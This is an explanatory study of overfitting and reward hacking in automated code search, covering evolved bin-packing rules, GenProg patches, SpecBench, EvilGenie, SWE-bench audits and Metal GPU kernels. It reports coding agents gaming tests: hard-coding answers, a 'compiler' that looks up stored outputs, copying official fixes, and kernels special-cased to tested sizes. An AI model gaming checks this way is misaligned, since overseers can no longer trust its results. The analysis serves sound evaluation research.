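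The other evolved rules did less badly. FS2 was the best of all ten on one dataset but ranked low overall. EoC came fourth overall and was the best on the benchmark's one Weibull dataset. FS1 came second overall, behind best fit. It did not win any dataset outright, but its results were close to best fit's on most of them. So a rule selected on one narrow kind of data does not always perform badly on other kinds.

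### What happens to FS1 when the units change

FS1 is a list of if/else rules that turns the gap into a score:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| up to 2 | 4 |
| above 2, up to 3 | 3 |
| above 3, up to 5 | 2 |
| above 5, up to 7 | 1 |
| above 7, up to 21 | between 0.90 and 0.98 |
| above 21 | 0.99 |

These thresholds are absolute numbers rather than fractions of the bin's capacity. They made sense for bins of 150 units and items of at least 20, but a packing problem has no natural unit. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies every item and bin size by 1,000 without changing the best packing.

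Suppose the bins hold 150 units and the first two items had sizes 82 and 95, so each went into its own bin. The next item has size 50.

| Bin | Space left | Gap | FS1's score | Gap × 1,000 | FS1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68 | 18 | 0.98 | 18,000 | 0.99 |
| Second | 55 | 5 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.99 |
| Empty | 150 | 100 | 0.99 | 100,000 | 0.99 |

In the original units, FS1 chooses the second bin and leaves a gap of 5. After rescaling, all three bins have the same score, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The fixed program picks the highest score with argmax from NumPy, a numerical library for Python. According to NumPy's documentation, argmax returns the first of several equal maxima. The item therefore goes into the first bin and leaves a gap of 18,000, which is too small for any later item, since the smallest of them has size 20,000.

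When sizes are multiples of 1,000, only a gap of zero still gets a different score. The rescaled FS1 is therefore first fit, except that it takes an exact fit wherever it finds one. On the evenly spread data with 1,000 items, its excess would probably rise from 2.47% to near first fit's 5.23%, perhaps a little lower because of the exact fits.

This may also help explain why FS1 did well across the benchmark. In one dataset, capacities are 500,000 or more and gaps of 21 units or less are rare, so FS1 must behave almost exactly like first fit. First fit is a decent rule nearly everywhere, so part of FS1's apparent ability to generalise could come from the tie rule, which nobody evolved, rather than from the thresholds the search found. Counting how often FS1 and first fit choose different bins on each dataset would settle the question.

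EoH is also sensitive to units, because its preference for tight fits shrinks exponentially with the size of the gap. Developers could easily catch this problem by multiplying all item and bin sizes by a constant and checking that every item still goes into the same bin. The test does not require knowing the best packing, and first fit and best fit both pass it.

FS1 would also pass if its thresholds were shares of the capacity, about 5% and 14%, instead of 7 and 21 units. That would fix the units, but the rule would still not be general. If some items had size 5, a gap of 18 would be usable, but FS1 would still not leave one.

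### Whether the constants are robust

Sim and colleagues also used a standard tuning program to look for better constants in the evolved rules. For each rule, they ran the tuner on five instances from the distribution used to select that rule. Across the whole benchmark, the average excess of four rules changed by at most 2.5%, and for EoC the tuner found nothing better than the original constants. They conclude that the evolved rules are robust.

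That seems right for FS2, FSW and EoH, which hardly changed on their own kind of data either. FS1 is different.

| Evenly spread data | FS1 | FS1 after tuning | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items | 5.30 | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| 250 items | 4.19 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| 500 items | 3.11 | 5.54 | 5.37 |
| 1,000 items | 2.47 | 5.16 | 4.94 |

Tuning removed nearly all of FS1's advantage, and on the two larger datasets the tuned rule did worse than best fit. This loss is not visible in the average over the whole benchmark, possibly because the thresholds have little effect in datasets where most gaps are far above 21.

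The constants clearly matter, but this doesn't show that small changes to them are harmful, since the tuner could move each threshold as high as 100. Five instances is also a very small sample. If each had 120 items, as in FunSearch's training data, a perfect packing would need about 48 bins. One bin more or less would change the result on that instance by two percentage points, so the tuner could easily have selected poor constants by chance.

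### Why the rules work, and whether simpler ones match them

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the evolved rules do. The easiest to understand, FS1, puts an item in a bin if it would leave a gap of 7 units or less. Otherwise, it takes the first bin where the gap would be above 21. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. The search produced six separate branches for gaps in this range, all with the same effect.

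Avoiding these gaps helps because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 can never be filled. Best fit creates many such gaps, whereas opening another bin keeps more space usable for later items. The strategy therefore needs few items small enough to fill a modest gap, and enough items still to come to fill the bins it has left open. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that their rules avoided small gaps. Herrmann and Pallez showed how much the number of items still to come matters. With fewer than about 90 items, FS1 did worse on average than best fit, even though the sizes came from the distribution used to select it.

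FSW follows a similar strategy on Weibull data, where only about 8% of items are smaller than 20. It takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise, it tends to use the emptiest open bin if that would leave a gap of more than about 20, and opens a new bin if not. This description is approximate. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and the researchers found it by comparing FSW's choices with those of a hand-designed rule, item by item. People can read FSW's few lines of code without being able to predict what it will do.

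Herrmann and Pallez then wrote the strategy down as a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If some bin would have a gap of at most a, put the item into the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a simple rule such as first fit, but only among bins where the gap would be at least about b.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on evenly spread sizes and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On Weibull sizes, a version with a = 1 and b = 21 that prefers the emptiest bin used 0.12% fewer bins than FSW and 3.39% fewer than best fit. The researchers picked the best thresholds for each distribution, so the 0.12% lead is best treated as a tie. But a rule with two thresholds matched the evolved code, and finding them took minutes on a laptop. Several other pairs of thresholds did about equally well, which suggests that the strategy does not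 depend on fine-tuning them.

The two-threshold rule also wastes fewer bins than FSW when it performs badly. In the example where every item has size 10 and the bins hold 100, the version with a = 1 and b = 21 puts seven items in each bin. It would need 143 bins for 1,000 items, compared with 500 for FSW and 100 for best fit. The two thresholds are also easy to reset when the data change.

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing results are not enough to support a claim of mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so beating best fit there did not mean solving a problem that experts had tried and failed to solve. However, they acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. The search was useful because it showed that best fit could be improved on, even if people could then replace the code it produced with something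 simpler.

### When a specialist is good enough

A company that packs only one kind of item has no reason to care how a rule performs on 12 academic datasets. If its items follow the Weibull distribution used in the test, FSW saves it about 34 bins for every 1,000 in the lower bound. Whether that saving justifies using FSW depends on how often the company has to pack other kinds of items.

The benchmark gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliar work would erase FSW's advantage. Let q be the share of work that resembles the full benchmark instead of the Weibull data. FSW's average excess is then 0.69(1 − q) + 113.21q, and best fit's is 4.14(1 − q) + 5.85q. The two are equal when q is about 3%, and above that the company would be better off with best fit. The true figure depends on the kind of unfamiliar work, but FSW clearly needs very stable inputs.

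How well the evolved rules perform also depends on the kind of change. In another experiment, Sim and colleagues kept item sizes between 20 and 100 and searched for orders in which one rule beat all the others. They then ran each rule on the instances that other rules had won. FS2 came within 1% of the winner on 28% of these instances, FS1 on 20% and best fit on 12%. The two evolved rules therefore performed well on awkward orders, as long as the sizes stayed in the range they were selected on. On the 12 independent datasets, best fit was ahead again, with 40% against 30% for FS1 and 27% for FS2.

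Google's data centres are the best practical test of the specialist's case. AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, produced a scoring rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to Google's machines. Assigning jobs resembles bin packing where each item has more than one size, because a job needs both processor time and memory. A machine out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* describes these "stranded resources" as the target of the new rule.

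Google's checks went further than those in the original bin-packing work. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes how the search scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Google then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads the search had not used, deployed it, and measured the result again across its machines. By May 2025, the rule had been running for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

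This is good evidence that a specialised rule can be worth having. The test on recent workloads included some natural change over time, and the measurements after deployment did not rely on the simulator. Those measurements also covered the conditions Google cares about, so poor performance on somebody else's workloads would not count against the rule. But an average over all data centres could hide losses in some of them, and a year of good results does not guarantee that the rule will suit a different mix of jobs, so Google would have to keep measuring.

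### Selecting on more varied problems

Developers who can't rely on stable inputs could score candidate rules on more varied datasets. Running the search on all 12 of Sim's datasets would have exposed FSW's failures immediately. The developers would still have to decide how to combine the results. If every instance counted equally, the one dataset that supplies 63% of them would dominate the score, and a rule could gain there while getting worse on several others. Developers could prevent this by applying the stricter criterion suggested for Overcooked partners and rejecting any change that lowers the score on any dataset, though this would also reject some useful specialists.

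*Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search* (2025) applied the method to three-dimensional packing, where the evolved rule performed about as well as a simple human-designed one. The researchers then used the rule's scoring function inside a stronger hand-built search method. This combination rivalled established solvers but became less effective as the constraints tightened.

Some newer systems evolve a set of different rules instead of one rule for everything. For online packing, a program would then have to choose a rule based on the items seen so far. A simple version could run FSW while the sizes look like the Weibull data and switch to best fit when many small items arrive. In the example with items of size 10, it could switch after a few dozen items and avoid most of the waste. Like the route-finder that kept its old rule for unfamiliar buildings, this program would have a safe fallback,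 but the fallback would help only if the program switched in time.

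## Automatic bug fixes that pass the tests

Before a loop can evolve packing rules, someone has to choose the data and write the scoring code. A loop that fixes bugs can often use the software project's existing *test suite* instead, a collection of small checks that each run the program on one input and compare the result with the expected one. But developers write these checks to catch their own mistakes, and an automatic search makes different ones. Researchers ran into this problem years before language models could write useful code.

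### How GenProg searched for a patch

GenProg is an early repair system for programs written in C. It needs the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that already pass and represent behaviour worth keeping. As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *GenProg* (2012), the search works as follows:

1. GenProg records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only in the failing test gets a weight of 1. One that also runs in a passing test gets a small weight, such as 0.01, and one that the failing test never reaches gets 0.
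2. It creates variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. Statements with higher weights are more likely to change.
3. It runs the tests on each variant and computes a score from the number of tests passed.
4. It picks parents for the next generation, favouring high scores, and combines and mutates them.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test or the budget runs out. It then removes any changes that the variant does not need to pass.

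GenProg builds its fixes only from code already in the program, on the assumption that a program missing a check in one place often has the right check somewhere else. In one example, a web server used the length that a client declared for incoming data without checking it, so an attacker could declare a negative length and take control of the server. Another part of the server did check the length, and GenProg fixed the bug by copying that check.

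Le Goues and colleagues point out that a server that ignores every request would also survive the attack, so they added a test that fetches a web page. Even then, a variant that deleted only the code for receiving data would pass both tests. In practice they used more tests. In their experiments on 16 programs, an average of 77% of runs produced a patch.

### What the accepted patches did

A larger evaluation credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that result. Only 110 of them produced the right output on every test, and only five patches, covering two of the 105 defects, were correct.

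The other 304 patches passed because of faults in the scoring code for two projects. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so a patch could pass while producing the wrong image. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched copy. If a patch made PHP crash, the script could crash too, and the scoring code could count this as a pass because it read only a part of the exit status that is zero after such a crash. Passing a test by breaking the program that scores it is reward hacking even in the narrow sense, although a random search has no intention to cheat.

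Of the 110 patches that passed every test, 105 were still wrong, and better scoring code would not have caught them. Most of the patches (104 of the 110) were equivalent to a single deletion, either removing a line or block or inserting a command that skipped the code after it. Often, only one test used the feature containing the bug, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One patch deleted a faulty safety check in libtiff, which reopened a vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code.

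Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove behaviour. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three, while GenProg found them for 18 and two. GenProg's more elaborate search therefore did no better than simple deletion on these defects.

### A patch that works by deleting a check

For example, suppose a bank lets customers withdraw any amount up to their full balance. The function below returns the balance after a withdrawal and should leave it unchanged if the customer asks for more than that.

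```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        return balance
    return balance - amount
```

The code uses `>=` where it should use `>`, so a customer with 100 in the account cannot withdraw all of it. The test suite contains the first two rows of this table.

| Test | Correct result | Original | After deleting the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `withdraw(100, 30)` | 70 | 70 | 70 |
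| `withdraw(100, 100)` | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| `withdraw(100, 150)` | 100 | 100 | −50 |

Deleting the `if` statement and the line inside it raises the score from one test out of two to two out of two, so the loop accepts the patch. The patch fixes the reported bug, but it also lets customers withdraw money they do not have. The third test detects this silent regression. The original and the patched version each pass two of the three tests, although the new bug would be much worse for most banks.

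Adding the third test would stop GenProg from accepting the deletion, but would not help it find the right fix. GenProg moves whole statements and does not edit the conditions inside them, so it cannot change `>=` to `>`. The function's only comparison gives the same answer for withdrawals of 100 and 150, so no rearrangement of its statements can pass all three tests.

Qi and colleagues repaired the scoring code, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. One likely reason is that GenProg could not express the right fixes. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most defects had only one failing test and a variant could not get partial credit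 for it.

### Testing patches with a second suite

Qi and colleagues judged each patch individually. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting on a larger scale, with two independent test suites per program. They collected 998 faulty student submissions for six assignments in a beginners' course. For each assignment, the instructor had written one suite from the requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

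One study gave GenProg, an automatic repair tool, the instructor's tests and held out the generated ones. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed every test used to create it but only 75.0% of the held-out tests. Patches were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests.

The results were much worse when the researchers swapped the two test suites. One assignment asked students for a function that returns the median of three numbers. One student's version passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg's patch for it passed all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's. Half of the generated tests contained repeated numbers, such as 0, 0 and 1, for which faulty logic can easily give the right answer. A test suite can evidently run every branch of a program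 without testing everything the program should do.

The students overfitted too, although they never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many they had passed. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the 75% figure may not apply to professional software.

### SpecBench and programs that pass in pieces

Current coding agents can write new code, so they can make the one-character fix that GenProg could not. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the programs they build also work beyond the tests the agents can see. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel. The reference versions of these two programs have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines, respectively.

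For each task, an agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, which it can run as often as it likes. The visible tests mostly check features one at a time. For a database, they might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. The held-out tests combine these features in a single query. The specification warns that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both suites. If s_visible and s_held-out are the shares of tests passed, the main measure is

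gap = s_visible − s_held-out.

The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They varied how the outer loop chose which version to develop further. In roughly 2,000 runs, nearly all combinations came close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the loop. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, and no type of loop was best for every agent.

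The gap also tended to grow with program length. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. This increase describes runs with unusually large gaps, not typical runs, and program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case came from Codex on a task to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The loop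 selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

This is pure fingerprinting, but the researchers found few such deliberate exploits among the programs they inspected. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never connected them. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

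### Gaming, overfitting or inability

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, a wider definition than the one used here. They argue, correctly, that the specification already requires the combinations, so a program that meets it would pass both suites. This shows that a program with a gap is incomplete, but it doesn't explain why.

Ordinary mistakes alone can produce a gap between the pass rates of single-feature tests and tests that combine features. Suppose each feature works in 95% of cases and failures are independent. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, while a test that needs four features passes 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. The gap is about 14 points even though the agent has neither gamed the tests nor fitted its code to them. With eight features, it would be about 29 points.

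One experiment helps to separate overfitting from inability. The researchers expanded the visible suite with tests that combine features and left the held-out suite unchanged. On one database task, the gap between the two suites fell from 35 points to 9, which is about one of the task's 11 held-out tests. The agent could evidently connect the features once its score depended on it, which suggests that it had been overfitting.

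The gap hardly moved on several other tasks, which suggests that the agent was unable to close it. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and the researchers suggest that the agent struggled to satisfy more tests in tightly connected code. Chance may also have contributed, since gaps on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points across runs.

Some compilers had a gap of zero only because they did not work at all and passed no tests, visible or held-out. The held-out score is therefore a better guide to whether a program is useful, while the gap measures how misleading the visible score is.

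A gap can also arise when the tests leave out a kind of input. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had used GCC's "torture tests", a set of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed all of them, but they checked only that valid programs ran correctly. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs, which it accepted instead of reporting an error.

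The drop to 83.3% probably understates the problem, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the torture tests and were not new to this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

### Held-out tests and language-model judges

SpecBench relies on held-out tests to reveal bad programs. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found such tests less useful for detecting reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could easily cheat by reading or editing the test cases and the script that ran them. They held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

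On the 145 problems with clear requirements, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Brittle heuristics, such as code that solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones, made up 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions.

Across all problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, visible and held-out, while some of its hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests.

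A language model that read the problem and the final code did better. On clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. Gabor and colleagues found that adding held-out tests barely improved detection. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare judges were confirmed hacks. The researchers also didn't read every submission by hand, so they could have missed a hack that no check flagged.

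Differences in the held-out tests help reconcile the two studies. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so a heuristic that suited the pool often passed both. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made theirs different in kind from the visible tests. Held-out tests work best when they cover uses that the visible tests leave out. Such tests can catch a faulty program whatever the cause of the fault, but they do not show whether the agent cheated.

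A judge is most useful when the code is short and the trick is visible. It would probably recognise a table of stored outputs immediately, but it would have more trouble finding a missing connection between two features in a database of 30,000 lines. Gabor and colleagues cite other research in which judges did substantially worse on changes to real software projects than on contest problems. Held-out tests are also cheaper and less vulnerable to text written into the code to influence the judge, so they make a sensible first filter.

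Neither check can detect an agent that finds the official fix online and copies it, because the resulting code may be correct. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, examined logs of the commands an agent ran while fixing bugs. Attempts that retrieved solution material passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Training with a monitor for such behaviour and a filter for badly specified tasks reduced the share of problems solved through hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks. A company that only wants a bug fixed may not mind a copied fix, but copying is little evidence that the agent can repair the next bug.

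### Tests that reject correct code

The tests discussed so far were too easy to pass, but tests can also fail programs that do exactly what the task asks, which causes an update loop to discard good code. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a benchmark that had become a standard measure of coding ability.

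SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a report of the problem, but not the tests, which come from the project's own fix. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one, but many faulty tests remained.

For the audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description omitted. In one case, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was described. The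 remaining seven had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. The audit did not examine the remaining 362 problems. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave very little room for real progress.

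Some of that score may have come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

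Tests that reject correct code may also encourage cheating. Nine EvilGenie problems had faulty tests, such as one that accepted a single arbitrary answer when many were valid. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at clear problems. The sample is small, and hard-coding was sometimes nearly the only way to pass the faulty tests.

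OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In an example reported by The Decoder, the task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two. An update loop that used this test would reject code that followed the instructions and keep code that used two spaces.

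## Graphics-chip programs tuned to the measured sizes

A program for a graphics chip has to be fast as well as correct, and its speed can change sharply with the size of the problem. If an update loop measures speed at only three sizes, it may keep a program that is very fast at those sizes but slow or wrong at others.

A graphics chip, or GPU, gets its speed from doing thousands of small calculations at once. Programmers call the function it runs a *kernel*. To add two lists of a million numbers, an ordinary processor works through them pair by pair. On a GPU, the kernel describes how to add a single pair, and the chip runs a million copies of it, called *threads*, many at the same time. Apple's *Performing calculations on a GPU* shows how to turn a simple C function into a kernel in Metal, Apple's language for GPU code, but making a kernel fast is much harder than making it work.

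### Why speed depends on problem size

Either arithmetic or memory can limit a kernel's speed. When a kernel multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers), it uses each number many times, so the chip spends most of its time calculating. If one matrix is narrow, the kernel uses each number less often, and the chip spends more time waiting for data. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* says that the limit on one of its chips switches from memory to arithmetic at about 139 operations per byte of data. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 takes 2,730 operations per byte. If the second matrix has only 128 columns, the figure is 124, so memory becomes the limit.

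Speed can also drop suddenly because GPUs divide work into blocks. NVIDIA's A100 chip has 108 processors, and in one of the guide's examples each processor computes one block of the result at a time. A result with 1,536 columns makes exactly 108 blocks, which all run in one round. With 1,544 columns there are 117 blocks, and the last nine run in a second round that takes nearly as long as the first, so a result 0.5% wider takes roughly twice as long to compute.

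It is therefore normal for a kernel to use different code for different sizes. NVIDIA's own matrix library, for example, chooses a block size based on the dimensions of the problem.

### Metal-Sci and Metal-ZK

*Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten scientific computing tasks in May, including simulations of heat, sound waves, fluids and magnetism. In August, *Gaming Without an Attacker* added Metal-ZK, a set of twelve cryptography tasks. Many of these are building blocks of zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The models had to write in Metal. They have probably seen far less example code for it than for NVIDIA's chips, so they could rely less on remembered solutions.

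Each task comes with a working kernel to start from, tested configurations (usually three) and one held-out configuration. The held-out configuration changes the problem size in some tasks and the kind of arithmetic or data in others.

| Task | Tested | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of a cube | sides of 32, 64 and 128 | side of 256 |
| Random sampling | 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | 24 dimensions |
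| Magnetism simulation | grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 wide | grid 1,536 wide |
| Carry-less multiplication | 128-bit numbers | 256-bit numbers |
| Sorting curve points into buckets | evenly spread data | skewed data |

The update loop is simple, with one incumbent and one new candidate per round. The model receives the speed and correctness of the incumbent and the previous candidate on every tested configuration. Gallego ran the loop on an Apple M1 Pro chip, once for each combination of task and model. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds, and 30 runs finished in Metal-Sci and 35 in Metal-ZK.

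For each configuration i, let fᵢ be the kernel's speed as a share of the highest speed the hardware could reach on that task. Let cᵢ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. With three tested configurations, the selection score is

S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3) × c₁ × c₂ × c₃.

With n configurations, the score multiplies n speeds and takes the nth root. The correctness terms act as a gate, since one wrong output reduces the whole score to zero. A candidate replaces the incumbent only if its S is strictly higher. After the last round, the system measures the final incumbent on the held-out configuration, whose score is

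Φ = f\* × c\*,

where the star marks the held-out case. The model never sees Φ during the search. Dividing the winner's S and Φ by those of the starting kernel gives its speed-up on the tested and held-out configurations.

The first part of S is a geometric mean, so doubling the speed on any one of the three configurations raises it by 26%, whatever the previous speed. *Metal-Sci* argues that this makes it hard to gain by fitting a single size, but it happened in a run on the magnetism task. Opus's winner ran at 0.96 times the original speed on both larger grids and still raised the score by a factor of 1.13. Its speed on the smallest grid must therefore have risen by a factor of about 1.13³ ÷ 0.96², or 1.57. Rejecting any candidate that is slower on a tested configuration could have prevented this.

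### How many gains transferred

Gallego counts a run as a gain if its winner scores at least 1.05 times as high as the starting kernel. The gain transfers if the winner is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. Of 53 gains, 16 (30%) did not transfer.

Many of the successful kernels were substantial improvements. In a task that multiplies and adds points on a curve, Opus's winning kernel ran 2.70 times as fast in the tests and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. It read all the curve's parameters from its input and had no special code for any of them. But a kernel can lose most of its gain and still pass the 1.05 threshold for transfer. In the bucket task, another Opus kernel was 8.36 times as fast on evenly spread data but only 1.18 times as fast on skewed data.

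Gallego grouped the failures by cause, along with four winners that passed only because the task description revealed the held-out case.

| Cause | Winners | Speed-up on the held-out case |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to a tested configuration | 9 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Wrong answers on untested inputs | 2 | none, since the output was wrong |
| Method fitted to the tested data or sizes | 3 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
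| Harmless, no room for improvement | 2 | 1.00 and 1.01 |
| Held-out case disclosed, so the winner passed | 4 | 4.08 to 16.3 |

In the two harmless cases, the starting kernel already used nearly all the available memory speed on the held-out size, so even a better kernel could not run faster. Removing these cases leaves 14 failures out of 53, or 26%. Adding the four disclosed cases to those 14 gives 18 out of 53, or 34%. The choice of what to count creates less uncertainty than the small sample does. Even if all 53 gains were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the original 30% would run from about 20% to 44%.

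The paper calls every cause in the table except the harmless one a mode of *fingerprinting*. The definition used here is narrower because it requires the program to recognise a configuration, and a method can be fitted to the tested data without doing that. For example, the bucket kernels that assumed evenly spread data are ordinary overfitting.

A gain that fails to transfer does not always leave the kernel worse off. On the held-out case, four of the 16 winners ran at about the starting kernel's speed, ten were slower, and two gave wrong answers. Six of the ten slower kernels lost only 3% to 8% of their speed, which may be too little to measure reliably.

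On the heat simulation in Metal-Sci, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found anything better than the starting kernel, so the held-out comparison in both runs timed that kernel against itself. It measured 0.86 and 0.82 times its own speed. Timing errors can evidently approach a fifth, at least on that task, which is more than any of the losses on the magnetism and fluid tasks (3% to 12%). Timings in Metal-ZK may be steadier. When Gallego repeatedly measured the selection score of four starting kernels there, three varied by less than 1% and one by about 10%. Timing errors of this size cannot explain the wrong answers or the two kernels that became three to four times slower.

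Identifying the causes also involved some judgement. Claude Fable 5, a later model from the company that makes Opus, assigned the grades and had to cite the code or measurements responsible, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades, and its grades matched on 15. It classed Opus's small losses on the magnetism and fluid tasks as noise. If those losses are noise, there are 12 real failures, or 23%.

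### A Fourier transform with three fast sizes

A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. For a line of N points, the direct method uses all N inputs to calculate each output. A *fast Fourier transform* reuses intermediate results across outputs, so each output needs only about log₂ N steps. The task in Metal-Sci applies the transform along every line of a cube, in each of the three directions.

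GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast routine for each tested size and used the direct method for everything else. The part of the code that chooses a routine amounts to this:

```
if      (N == 32)  fast_32();
else if (N == 64)  fast_64();
else if (N == 128) fast_128();
else               direct_method();
```

On the tested cubes, the kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the original, by far the largest gain of the three models. On the held-out cube, with sides of 256, it ran at 0.23 times the original speed. Each output needed 256 multiplications instead of eight steps, or about 32 times as much arithmetic. The job took only a little over four times as long, probably because the starting kernel spent much of its time moving data.

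The fast routines used a stored table of 64 constants that covered sizes only up to 128. Supporting 256 would have needed a larger table or another way to calculate the constants. But the last line of the code did not affect the selection score, so the loop could not select for a better version of that line.

The starting kernel would have been a better fallback, since it was already a fast Fourier transform that worked at 256. If GPT-5.5 had kept it, the new program should have been almost three times as fast as the original on the tested cubes and about as fast on the larger one.

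### A sampler that gave wrong answers in 24 dimensions

Another Metal-Sci task is to draw random samples from a d-dimensional bell-shaped distribution using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The starting kernel works for different values of d because its loops run d times. Opus replaced it with three versions that fix d at 8, 16 and 32 respectively.

Fixing d helps because when a loop's length is set in advance, the compiler can write out every step and keep the numbers in the chip's fastest storage. In eight dimensions, this change raised the speed from 121 to 970 billion operations per second in one round, after five rounds with little progress. The final kernel was 10.6 times as fast as the original across the tested dimensions.

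However, the code sent every value of d other than 8 and 16 to the version for 32. In 24 dimensions, it therefore ran 32-dimensional calculations on 24-dimensional data. The samples' covariance, which describes how the dimensions vary together, was about ten standard deviations from its target. Nothing crashed, and the output would have looked like plausible random numbers to a user. An error message for unsupported dimensions would at least have warned the user not to trust the code.

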